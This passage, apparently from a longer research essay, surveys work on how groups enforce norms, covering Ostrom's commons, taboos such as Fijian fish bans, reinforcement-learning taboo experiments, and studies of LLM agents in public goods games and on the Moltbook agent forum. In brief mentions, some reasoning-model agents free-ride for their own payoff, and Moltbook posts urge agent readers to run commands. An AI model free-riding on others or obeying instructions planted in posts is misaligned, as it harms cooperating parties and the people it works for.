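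Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social Learning Promotes Institutions for Governing the Commons*, compared peer punishment with a punishment fund in a model whose players copy successful strategies. Peer punishers did better than players who paid into the fund if the fund punished only those who did not contribute to the pot. If it also punished players who had not paid into it, those who paid did better. The fund is stable, but players pay into it even when there is nobody to punish. In the example, this leaves four full contributors with 30 tokens each after every round instead of 32.

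People take this cost into account when they can choose. In *Self-Organization for Collective Action* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), groups voted to have a formal system of fines, peer punishment or no sanctions. Their votes depended on how expensive the formal system was. They chose peer punishment surprisingly often and used it successfully.

### Monitors and small fines in shared pastures and canals

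The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared land or water for generations, some for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes several ways they gave people a reason to enforce the rules. The Swiss village of Törbel, for example, has had a rule since 1517 that no villager may send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. The official who enforced it could keep half the fines.

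Around Valencia in Spain, farmers along a canal take water in turn. The next farmer in line checks that the current user doesn't take too long, and the current user checks that the next one doesn't start early. Both are there anyway and are protecting their own water, so monitoring takes almost no extra effort.

Ostrom found that in lasting systems the monitors were either users or accountable to the users, who could dismiss a guard for taking bribes or not turning up. Sanctions were usually graduated, with a small fine for a first offence and larger ones for repeated or serious offences.

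A small first fine may be too low to deter anyone who weighs only the expected fine against the gain, but it warns the offender that somebody noticed and reassures the other users that offences are detected. Ostrom argued that most people will keep to a rule if they believe that others are doing so. A heavy fine on a farmer who took extra water once to save a crop could cause resentment without making anyone more reliable.

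Ostrom mainly chose systems that had survived, so we cannot tell from her cases how often similar arrangements fail. But *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 later studies and found her principles well supported. It is less clear how well the principles transfer to software. The farmers knew one another and could not easily leave, whereas a program with a bad reputation may be able to return under a new name.

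### Reputation and exclusion

Refusing to deal with an offender can take less effort than punishing it, and may save the refuser from a loss. *A Peer-to-Peer Normative System to Achieve Social Order* (Grizard, Vercouter and colleagues, 2007) proposes such a system for networks in which agents exchange files without a central server. Each agent has a controller, a separate program that observes the messages the agent sends and receives. If the controller detects a violation, it lowers the offender's reputation and can share this rating with other controllers and with its own agent. Agents can then refuse to deal with the offender, and in the paper's experiments badly behaved agents ended up excluded.

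The agents decide for themselves whom to avoid, but the work of monitoring falls to a trusted third party, such as an internet provider, which runs the controllers. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proposes a system without such a party, in which LLM agents publicly gossip about one another's conduct and use what they hear to decide whom to help. This spreads the work of monitoring among the agents, but an agent could use gossip to damage a rival.

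Reputation also requires more information than a record of who refused to help whom. Suppose agent B has cheated several others, so agent A refuses to help it. If agent C learns only that A refused to help, C may avoid A as well. Punishing B then damages A's reputation, and second-order free riding returns. To avoid this, C needs to know what B did earlier and to agree with A that this justified the refusal.

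### LLM agents that can punish

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) reports an early test of Axelrod's ideas using LLM agents. Seven GPT-4 agents took an imaginary exam in which honest answers scored about 50 points and cheating added about 30. In the discussion afterwards, an agent could give up 20 of its own points to take 90 from another. The researchers told each agent how bold and how vengeful to be.

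Punishment was most frequent when both levels were high. But in two of the ten runs with high levels, almost everyone cheated, and agents who punished cheating were punished themselves because the other agents judged that they were disrupting order. Horiguchi and colleagues call this a kind of metanorm, though it is the reverse of Axelrod's, since it protected the cheats.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) summarises an experiment from *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) in which strategies evolved in a giving game. In each generation, twelve agents running on the same model decided over twelve rounds how much to give one another. The better-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, giving rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents and fell among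 GPT-4o agents. When agents could spend resources to punish others, Claude agents did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished too much and lost resources.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted a human experiment in which players choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round they picked a group and decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute. Agents in the group with sanctions could spend up to 20 more tokens to reward or punish the others. Each token spent either gave another agent one token or took away three. If everyone contributed fully, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

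| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% in the final rounds | Near 0% in the final rounds | 1.66 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 | 39.8 |
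| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100.0% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 | 37.0 |

The last four rows are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Agents running on o1-mini mostly avoided the group with sanctions and free-rode, explaining that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. But o3-mini at medium effort always joined the group with sanctions and never free-rode, although it contributed only about half its tokens. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

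Punishment can also destroy much of what agents earn. Rewards only moved tokens between agents, while each token spent on punishment eliminated four. Agents running on o3-mini at high effort contributed 12.6 tokens on average, which should have earned them about 47.5 tokens a round. They earned 37.0, less than if nobody had contributed or punished. GPT-4o agents, which never punished, earned more than Llama agents despite contributing five fewer tokens.

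GPT-4o's results also suggest that these agents did not need punishment, or perhaps even the threat of it, to keep contributing. We can't tell how much the threat mattered because there was no condition in which sanctions were unavailable to everyone.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, made that comparison in a game with the payoffs of the Zurich experiment. Groups of four played ten rounds with or without punishment, using Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes. The last column of the table shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means that higher contributors were punished more.

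| Players | Last-round contribution without punishment | Last-round contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | – |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

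Punishment raised human contributions by about 12 tokens but slightly lowered the agents' contributions at every model size. At three sizes the agents mainly punished high contributors, while the largest model punished low contributors. The punishment of high contributors was apparently not revenge, unlike antisocial punishment among people. Agents that received more punishment in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next, and at two of the three sizes the bias against high contributors was already present in the first round.

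These were small models from 2024, and the pattern of who got punished changed with the wording of the instructions. Teo's program also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not parse an agent's answer. The experiment is a reason not to assume that a human remedy will work on LLM agents, but it is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

### Criticism among agents on Moltbook

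Criticism puts little burden on the critic, so people have less reason to leave it to others. It can also influence people without a penalty behind it. Masclet, Noussair and colleagues (2003), in *Monetary and Nonmonetary Punishment in the Voluntary Contributions Mechanism*, let players in a public goods game send one another points that expressed disapproval but took away no money. Contributions at first rose about as much as they did with fines, but fines kept them higher in later rounds.

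A large natural test for LLM agents began in January 2026 with the launch of Moltbook, a discussion forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, and people can only watch. Agents there criticise one another. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flood of automated posts for creating and trading a digital token, which made up 96 per cent of all posts on 9 February. In communities unrelated to such tokens, agents wrote 886 different posts discussing the flood, of which 305 were complaints. Some came from communities that the flood had not reached. The complaints are evidence that agents object to spam, but not that the spammers took any notice.

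Manik and Wang (2026), in *Emergent decentralized regulation in a purely synthetic society*, found that the more a post told readers to do something, such as run a command, the more likely a reply was to warn against it. In 32 discussions, comments contained less of this language after the first warning. But the researchers had selected discussions in which earlier comments contained it, so some decline was likely anyway. Agents that received a warning showed no clear change in their next 5, 10 or 20 contributions. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), a companion study of the same posts, Manik and Wang note that they had no record of whether any agent carried out the instructions.

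Votes did not noticeably steer agents towards what was popular either. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, took ten consecutive posts by an agent and compared the agent's next ten with the most and least popular of them. If agents learned from votes, their new posts should have resembled the popular ones more than the unpopular ones. But the difference in resemblance was about the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Feng and colleagues found that agents posted more after their most popular post, and that their later posts matched their self-descriptions less closely. But this match also weakened over time anyway, so approval may not have caused the change in content.

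One reason for the lack of response is that agents rarely return to a discussion. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with similar human ones on Reddit. After a challenge such as a request for a source, the challenged author returned in 40.9 per cent of cases on Reddit and 1.2 per cent on Moltbook. Only 4 of the 1,005 challenges on Moltbook led to a continued exchange in which the author addressed the criticism.

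The researchers tested whether this was due to the models or to the way the forum presents information. They gave four models the same challenges but varied whether they could see the challenge's text, received a notification and could take more than one turn. Seeing the text generally mattered most. GPT-5.4 used phrases of clarification or concession in 40.9 per cent of replies when it saw the challenge and in 7.8 per cent when it saw no text. An unchallenging comment of the same length had no such effect. A forum could therefore get many more answers to criticism by making sure that agents read it.

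Anagnou and Salge warn, however, that LLM agents may apologise and promise to improve without changing what they do. They argue that a sanction can only influence an agent that acts as if it has something at stake, such as its resources or its standing with others. They propose testing this by making the sanction harsher. If the agent apologises more but behaves the same, the sanction is not affecting anything the agent acts to protect.

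## How taboos guide behaviour without reasons

An agent can weigh the penalties and criticism described so far against the gain from breaking a rule. But people who keep a taboo treat the act as out of the question, and may condemn someone for even considering an exception.

### Condemning people for thinking it over

In a taboo trade-off, someone puts a price on something their community treats as beyond price. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked student members of American political groups to judge a set of purchases. Some were ordinary, such as food or a lawyer's services, while others involved things not legally for sale, such as votes, human organs and adoption rights for orphans. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.7 for the ordinary purchases and 4.5 for the others.

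Libertarian students hardly minded either kind, so what counts as taboo depends on the community. The more outraged students also tended to disapprove of a student politician who would not act against a speaker who favoured selling adoption rights. Their disapproval is a mild form of the metanorm in Axelrod's simulation, because it is aimed at someone who fails to punish.

A second experiment tested whether people object to the weighing itself. Each of 228 participants read a story about Robert, a hospital director. In one version, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on other hospital needs. In the other, he had to choose which of two dying boys would get the only liver. In each version, he decided either quickly or after long thought. The table gives participants' average outrage, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

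| Robert's decision | Quick | After long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny instead of spending the money elsewhere | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Spends the money elsewhere | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Saves Johnny instead of the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Saves the other boy | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Johnny gets his transplant in both cells of the first row, but readers were more than twice as outraged when Robert thought for a long time before deciding than when he decided quickly. When the choice was between two lives, they preferred him to think for a long time.

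Tetlock and colleagues explain this by saying that some commitments rule out comparison. For example, a parent who works out what a child is worth in money has already failed as a parent. The readers may also have had a more practical reason to prefer a director who decides at once, since one who finds the choice difficult might choose the money next time.

These were reactions to imaginary cases, and people risk nothing by expressing outrage on a questionnaire. They also accept taboo trade-offs more easily than their declarations suggest. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that they often do so when someone presents the trade-off as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. Robert could say, for instance, that the $1 million would buy equipment to save other children.

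### What a flat rule saves and what it costs

A rule without exceptions is useful when agents are poor at judging individual cases. Suppose one moray eel in 20 carries enough poison to harm a pregnant woman's child, and that a safe meal counts as a gain of 1 and a harmful one as a loss of 100. A woman who eats 20 eels can expect 19 safe meals and one harmful one, a net loss of 81. If she never eats eel, she gains and loses nothing.

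If she tries to tell the safe eels from the dangerous one and is right 80 per cent of the time, she eats 15.2 of the 19 safe eels on average. But she also has a 20 per cent chance of eating the dangerous one, which is an average loss of 20, so she ends up 4.8 worse off than if she had kept to the ban. Keeping the ban only requires her to recognise an eel, while judging each eel is better only if she is right more than about 84 per cent of the time.

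The ban also leaves less to argue about. If the rule made an exception for women who badly needed food, any woman could claim that she did, and her neighbours would have to judge whether this was true. Under a flat ban, they only need to know what she ate. Similarly, people have less reason to offer a bribe to an official known to refuse all bribes than to one who might accept a large enough sum.

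Following a taboo without knowing the reason for it can become a disadvantage when circumstances change. If only one eel in 1,000 became dangerous, a woman who ate them all without checking them would gain 899 per 1,000 eels, and the ban would deprive her of that gain. If she knows that eels are forbidden but not why, she has no starting point for reconsidering the ban. And if the whole village avoids eels, nobody will find out that they have become safer.

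### Fish taboos in Fiji

Women on Yasawa Island in Fiji observe similar taboos. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied three villages there that depend on reef fish for protein. Some fish contain ciguatera, toxins from microscopic organisms that build up along the food chain, mostly in large predators. Of 60 randomly sampled adults, 58 per cent had had fish poisoning at least once. The toxins can also harm a foetus and pass to an infant in breast milk.

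The researchers asked mothers about 17 kinds of food. More than 87 per cent said the toxic species on the list (rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle) were taboo during pregnancy. During breastfeeding, only a slim majority still avoided shark, and most women ate turtle. The rest of the village ate all of these animals regularly, so people could still discover whether they were dangerous.

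Seventy-five women then recalled when they had been ill from fish, over a total of 269 pregnancies.

| Period of a woman's life | Fish poisonings per year |
|---|---|
| Adulthood, except pregnancy and breastfeeding | 0.070 |
| Pregnancy | 0.043 |
| Last 28 weeks of pregnancy | 0.048 |
| Breastfeeding | 0.027 |

Many women avoid fish altogether in early pregnancy because the smell makes them feel sick, so the last 28 weeks are a better test of the taboos. The rate was about 30 per cent lower in those weeks than in the rest of adulthood, and about 60 per cent lower during breastfeeding.

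This is good evidence that the taboos cover the right species, but weaker evidence that they caused the whole drop in poisoning. Almost all the women kept the main taboos, so the researchers could not compare them with women who didn't. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that other changes during pregnancy and breastfeeding could have lowered the rates. The lowest rate also came during breastfeeding, when women avoided fewer species. This may be because women resist the toxins better after pregnancy, in which case the taboos did not cause the whole drop. The study also measured poisoning in the mothers, not the health of their babies.

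Most women had learned the taboos from their mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a quarter mentioned respected "wise women", and fewer than 5 per cent mentioned their own experience. The villagers knew about fish poisoning and had a name for it, but it isn't clear from these answers whether the women saw it as the reason for the taboos.

People who learn a prohibition without its reason can also extend it too far. A minority of the women avoided freshwater eels, which are not toxic but which villagers consider similar to morays. These women also disagreed more often with the common view about other foods. Henrich and Henrich suggest that women who had received unclear advice reasoned by analogy.

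### Reasons that people give

People often have an explanation for a taboo, but the explanation can be wrong even if the taboo is useful. The Sikuani of Colombia avoid large, carnivorous fish during pregnancy because they believe the spirits protecting water animals would otherwise cause disease. *Fish consumption during menarche, menstruation, pregnancy and postpartum in Sikuani women* points out that such fish accumulate more pesticides and heavy metals than other fish.

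Some people do give reasons for following taboos. In rural Cambodia, women cited the mother's health for 69 per cent of the foods they avoided around childbirth and tradition for only 4 per cent, according to *Restricting diet for perceived health benefit*. But giving a medical reason for a taboo doesn't show that following it improves health. Some women in South Africa's Eastern Cape blamed children's ringworm and weak immune systems on mothers who had eaten fish, potatoes or peaches while pregnant. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* reports that no research has established such a link.

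These taboos can deprive people of food they need. A senior health official quoted in *Socio-Ecological Factors That Influence Infant and Young Child Nutrition in Kiribati* said that pregnant women avoid octopus, a source of protein, because of a belief that it makes the baby bald. A taboo can also benefit one part of a community and disadvantage another. The review *Food taboos* finds that some groups in Papua New Guinea use taboos to keep certain foods for themselves.

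### Taboos that protect species and places

Taboos also limit how people use wild plants and animals. Colding and Folke (2001) surveyed such rules in *Social taboos* and sorted them into six types. Some protect a species altogether, or only at a vulnerable stage of its life. Others close a place or a season, or forbid a method of hunting or fishing. The sixth type restricts what certain people may take, for example according to their age or sex. A taboo on hunting in a sacred grove can protect wildlife much as a nature reserve does, without rangers to enforce it.

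The survey shows how these taboos could protect nature but doesn't measure how much they have. A taboo on hunting an animal protects nothing if nobody wanted to hunt it anyway or if hunters ignore the taboo. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare similar places with and without the taboo and check whether people obey it. Cinner (2007) noted that studies in Papua New Guinea, Indonesia and Kenya had shown that traditional practices can conserve marine life. But few researchers had examined whether taboos helped conservation in Madagascar, especially in the sea.

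Any such benefit may also be unintended. Colding and Folke (1997), in *The Relations Among Threatened Species, Their Protection, and Taboos*, analysed 70 taboos that forbid all use of a species. They do not suggest that people adopted these taboos because the animals were endangered, since people avoid species for many other reasons. A taboo that protects a species by accident is unlikely to change as the species becomes rarer or more common. It may stay in force when the animal is plentiful, while a rarer animal nearby has no protection.

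### The berry experiment

A simulation can show the same community with and without a taboo, which field studies rarely do. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to test how a taboo helps agents avoid a food whose harm appears only later. The agents were small neural networks that began with random actions and no knowledge of the game.

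Each population had 12 agents, 8 of which played at a time. They moved around a grid of 33 by 12 squares, where berries of 24 colours were so plentiful that the agents hardly had to compete. A berry was worth 4 points. Pink berries were poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate one, the poison reduced the value of every berry it ate to 1 point.

The agents could also fire a beam at one another. In two of the three conditions, an agent that ate a taboo berry was marked by a change of colour that the other agents could see but it could not. The mark disappeared once another agent had punished the marked agent.

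| Action | Points for the punisher | Points for the target | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |
| Punishing a marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |

The researchers compared three conditions:

- **No taboo:** agents were never marked, so punishing always cost the punisher points.
- **A useful taboo:** agents that ate the poisonous berry were marked.
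- **A useful and a pointless taboo:** agents were marked if they ate either the poisonous berry or one particular harmless berry.

Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. If an agent ate a berry every five steps, it would have eaten 20 more before the poison took effect, and any of them could have been the cause. Working out which earlier action led to a later result is called the credit assignment problem. The taboo made this easier because another agent could take 35 points from the offender soon after it gained 4 from the berry. The offender could then learn to avoid pink berries without connecting them with the poison.

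With either set of taboos, the agents soon spent less time poisoned than agents without taboos. After the initial learning, they also earned more in total, even after losses from punishment. They first stopped punishing unmarked agents, then got better at punishing marked ones, and only then ate fewer taboo berries.

Surprisingly, agents learned to avoid the poison faster when a harmless berry was also taboo. Later in training, these agents even ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with a single taboo, although twice as many kinds were forbidden.

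Köster and colleagues attribute this to a difference between punishing and complying. An agent uses the same skills to punish whichever berry the offender ate, since it has to spot a marked agent, get close and aim, but it has to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. The second taboo produced more offenders early on, which gave the agents more practice in punishing. As they improved, punishment became faster and more certain, so offenders could learn from it more easily.

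Two further results support this explanation. Among the 15 populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth. The populations with both taboos showed a similar but weaker tendency, which could be due to chance. The researchers also put trained agents one at a time into a room containing only one berry or one marked agent. Those trained with both taboos avoided the poisonous berry more and punished the marked agent more readily.

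The advantage of the second, pointless taboo was temporary. A 2020 preprint reported better outcomes in the middle stages of learning. The abstract of the 2022 article says more broadly that the taboo improved overall returns, but the detailed results again limit the benefit to the middle. When the researchers divided training into ten equal periods, populations with both taboos earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the fourth and fifth remained significant.

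The pointless taboo also did little harm, because it ruled out just one of the 23 harmless kinds of berry. A taboo on a group's main food would do much more harm. Breaking either taboo produced the same mark, so what an agent learned from punishing one offence applied directly to the other. If the marks had looked different, the pointless taboo would probably have given less useful practice.

The main limit of the experiment is that the researchers chose which berries were taboo and built in a reward for enforcing the taboo. The program detected every violation, and punishers gained a net 15 points, so they had no reason to leave punishment to others. The experiment shows that agents can learn to uphold a taboo under these conditions and benefit from it, but not that they would invent a useful taboo or enforce one if doing so lost them points.

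### Silly rules as a sign of enforcement

An earlier model gives a different reason why pointless rules might help a group. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule silly if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else. The people who follow such a rule may still take it seriously.

One example comes from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. By custom, they use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used 9. Ethnographers found little practical purpose in many of these customs, but the other villagers mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers.

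In the model, people learn from such reactions how likely their neighbours are to punish more serious offences. In each interaction, a potential offender meets a victim and a bystander, and obeys the rule only if the bystander is someone who punishes violations. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the offender obeys and loses 1 otherwise. Belonging to the group is therefore worthwhile if more than half its members are punishers. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses, but still sees whether the bystander is a punisher.

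This information matters most when members have become unsure of one another. Suppose a member believes that 60 per cent of the others are punishers, but with only as much confidence as two observations would give. Meeting one bystander who doesn't punish lowers the estimate to 40 per cent, and the member may leave the group. If the member had the confidence that 50 observations would give, the estimate would fall only to 59 per cent. Silly rules let members make many observations while they have little at stake.

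Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members in which 60 per cent were punishers but confidence had suddenly dropped. When nine interactions in ten concerned silly rules and punishers lost little by punishing, about three-quarters of the groups survived the whole test, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost more members. When the true share of punishers fell to 40 per cent, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner.

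The benefit disappears if silly rules reduce payoffs too much. Punishers in the model lose a small amount in every interaction by signalling that they will act. If they lose 0.02 each time, they lose 0.2 over ten interactions. If only one of the ten concerns an important rule, this equals the victim's expected gain from that interaction (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). At 0.02 per interaction, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly. Silly rules also brought losses without any benefit when members were already confident about one another.

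The model also assumes that anyone who enforces silly rules enforces important ones too, much as Axelrod used a single level of vengefulness for two kinds of punishment. In a village where people mocked anyone wearing the wrong feathers but ignored theft, the mockery would make people feel safer from theft than they were.

Silly rules have since become useful for testing LLM agents. A model's training may already cover the rule against theft, but the model has to learn an invented rule from the group. *Reading the Room* (2026), for example, includes norms that require agents to replace an ordinary word with a made-up one, such as "brimble" for "because".

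### How taboos lapse

The designers could have imposed a hard constraint that made the agents unable to pick up pink berries. The agents would then have avoided the poison without any punishment or learning. But the designers would have had to know beforehand which berry was poisonous, and the ban would have remained even if pink berries had become safe.

Agents could still eat the forbidden berries under the taboo. Trained agents tended to avoid them even when alone, with nobody to punish them, so in a limited sense they had internalised the taboo. But the researchers had switched off learning for these tests. If the agents had kept learning with no punishers around, any that tried the harmless taboo berry would have gained 4 points, and the taboo would probably have faded.

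People can internalise a taboo as anxiety about violating what others expect. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) proposes that norms also sustain themselves because people who see a violator sanctioned become more likely to comply and to sanction others. If so, once people stop reacting to violations, others can become less likely to comply or to sanction, and the norm can weaken.

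Some food taboos have disappeared in eastern Uganda, according to women interviewed for *Unravelling taboos and cultural beliefs associated with hidden hunger*. One elderly woman recalled that the community used to stop women from eating mudfish, and another recalled that it used to forbid them chicken, but women there now eat both.

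## How agents learn norms, and how harmful norms persist

In the berry experiment, a change of colour marked the agents that others would gain by punishing. A newcomer to a real community sees no such marks and has to work out the rules from what others do, such as which acts they punish and which they avoid.

### Learning from what the group punishes

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn from punishment. In one of their games, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Berries of a colour grow faster when more of the garden has that colour, so the agents do best if they all plant the same colour. But half of the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. Every agent would also rather eat than plant, so the game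 combines a coordination problem with a temptation to free-ride.

An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so the others can see what it has been doing. Agents can fire a beam at one another. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards removes the target for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

The agents learn the group's rules as follows:

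1. Whenever one agent is close enough to hit another, the program records what the agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval and holding fire as approval. All agents receive all the records.
2. Each agent uses the records to train its own classifier, a neural network that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what the agent is looking at.
3. The agent gets a small extra reward for hitting someone when its classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 50 per cent or more. If it hits someone when the probability is lower, it pays a penalty, which was twice as large as the reward in the main experiments.
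4. The agent also learns from its ordinary rewards, including those it loses when others hit it.

Training makes the classifier more accurate by penalising confident mistakes. If the classifier puts the probability of a hit at 80 per cent, its error is −ln 0.8, or 0.22, when the hit happens and −ln 0.2, or 1.61, when it doesn't.

In 20 runs of the berry game, these agents concentrated on one colour more than agents without the classifier did, and earned more even after their losses from punishment. They also did better in a second game, in which they had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. They did not punish less than the other agents in either game, so the improvement must have come from their choice of whom to punish.

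The extra reward gives each agent a reason to punish, so the design avoids the second-order free-rider problem rather than solving it. Agents that learned only from the punishments they saw themselves still beat those without a classifier, but by less than agents that learned from public records.

Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let training continue in the pollution game, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. One possible reason is that once agents stop committing an offence, the classifier receives no more examples of it and no longer labels it as something the group disapproves of. Another is that agents still occasionally hit cooperative members by accident, and the classifier learns to recommend hitting them.

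### Inferring a rule from what others avoid

Taboos are hard for newcomers to learn partly because a rule that everyone obeys produces no punishments to learn from. But if other agents had a good reason to do something and still didn't do it, that is evidence of a rule.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that reason in this way. Suppose a newcomer believes there is a 5 per cent chance that a rule forbids picking apples on someone else's land. It then sees an agent walk past a ripe apple there. The newcomer estimates that an agent would do this 95 per cent of the time if the rule existed, and 50 per cent of the time if it didn't. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the rule exists:

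(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.50) = 0.0475 / 0.5225 ≈ 9%

Each further observation of the same kind multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by 0.95/0.50 = 1.9. Seeing someone pick an apple multiplies those odds by 0.05/0.50 = 0.1.

| What the newcomer has seen | Probability that the rule exists |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| One agent passing an apple | 9% |
| Five agents passing | 57% |
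| Ten agents passing | 97% |
| Ten agents passing, then one picking an apple | 76% |

The newcomer needs to estimate what agents would do without the rule. If the apples were sour and nobody wanted them, agents would walk past with or without a rule, and the newcomer would learn nothing about the rule by watching. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents make this estimate by working out what the others would plan to do with the rule and without it. They assume that everyone else knows the rules and mostly follows them.

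The researchers tested the design in a simulated orchard beside a river, where apples grew more slowly when the river was dirty. Three experienced agents followed five rules, including one that required cleaners to clean the river within 20 steps if it was more than 30 per cent dirty. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps and considered 68 possible rules. It learned most of the five, while earlier agents that learned by trial and error had needed millions of steps. But the comparison favours the newcomer, because the researchers gave it a list of possible rules and a model of how the orchard works.

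The newcomer also came to believe in many rules that did not exist. By the end, it had on average identified 83 per cent of the real rules, but only 32 per cent of the rules it believed in were real. For example, it sometimes concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty, when the others had avoided that situation by cleaning the river. It also tended to miss a real rule that obliged farmers to pay their cleaner in apples, because farmers had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed.

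Rules can also disappear as members come and go. In another experiment, the researchers replaced old agents with newcomers that knew none of the rules. The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. This was partly because each obligation applied to a single role, so newcomers had few agents to learn it from. The agents also reconsidered which rules to follow every ten steps, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through.

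Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that sanctions can provide both evidence of a rule and a reason to obey it. Their agents needed no sanctions, because the designers gave them a built-in cost for breaking any rule they believed in. A firm that builds all its own robots could reasonably do the same, but it cannot build that cost into a rival's robots.

### Deciding whose rules count

A newcomer could save much of this effort by consulting a public source of rules, such as a court or a written code. But communities ignore some codes, so the newcomer first has to find out whether the community follows the source. *Normative Modules* (2024) describes an LLM agent designed for this problem, which asks whether the community would criticise an act and whether an institution would criticise it. The agent learned to disregard an institution as more of the other agents ignored it.

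In Hadfield and Weingast's model, the court's classification matters only as long as the buyers act on it, so a newcomer has to watch what the community does as well as read the code.

### Conventions that nobody wrote

The newcomers discussed so far joined communities that already had rules. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied how a convention can form without anyone designing it, by having LLM agents play a naming game. In the main version, 24 agents ran on the same model. The program repeatedly paired two at random, and each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five encounters but did not know that it belonged to a larger group.

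Groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and within 15 rounds with three of them. The agents had no reason to seek agreement across the whole group, but just trying to match their next partner was enough to produce it.

Some letters won much more often than others, even though all were equally good. When agents using Llama 3.1, one of the models, could choose only between Q and M, they chose M 50.8 per cent of the time in their first encounter, which is not significantly different from an even split. By their third encounter, they chose it 56.3 per cent of the time.

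The difference came from how the model reacted to failure. Agents nearly always kept a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. But agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while agents that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q in only 45 per cent. Testing each agent before it met any others would not have revealed this bias.

Critics have objected that LLMs might just be reproducing what their training data contain about such games, and that repeating a letter that has just succeeded is trivial. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that the second objection overlooks the collective bias. This seems right, and the bias also counts against the first objection, since the standard theory of the game predicts that equally good names win equally often. The agents' agreement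 is less surprising, because the payoffs reward matching.

### When the size of the group decides the result

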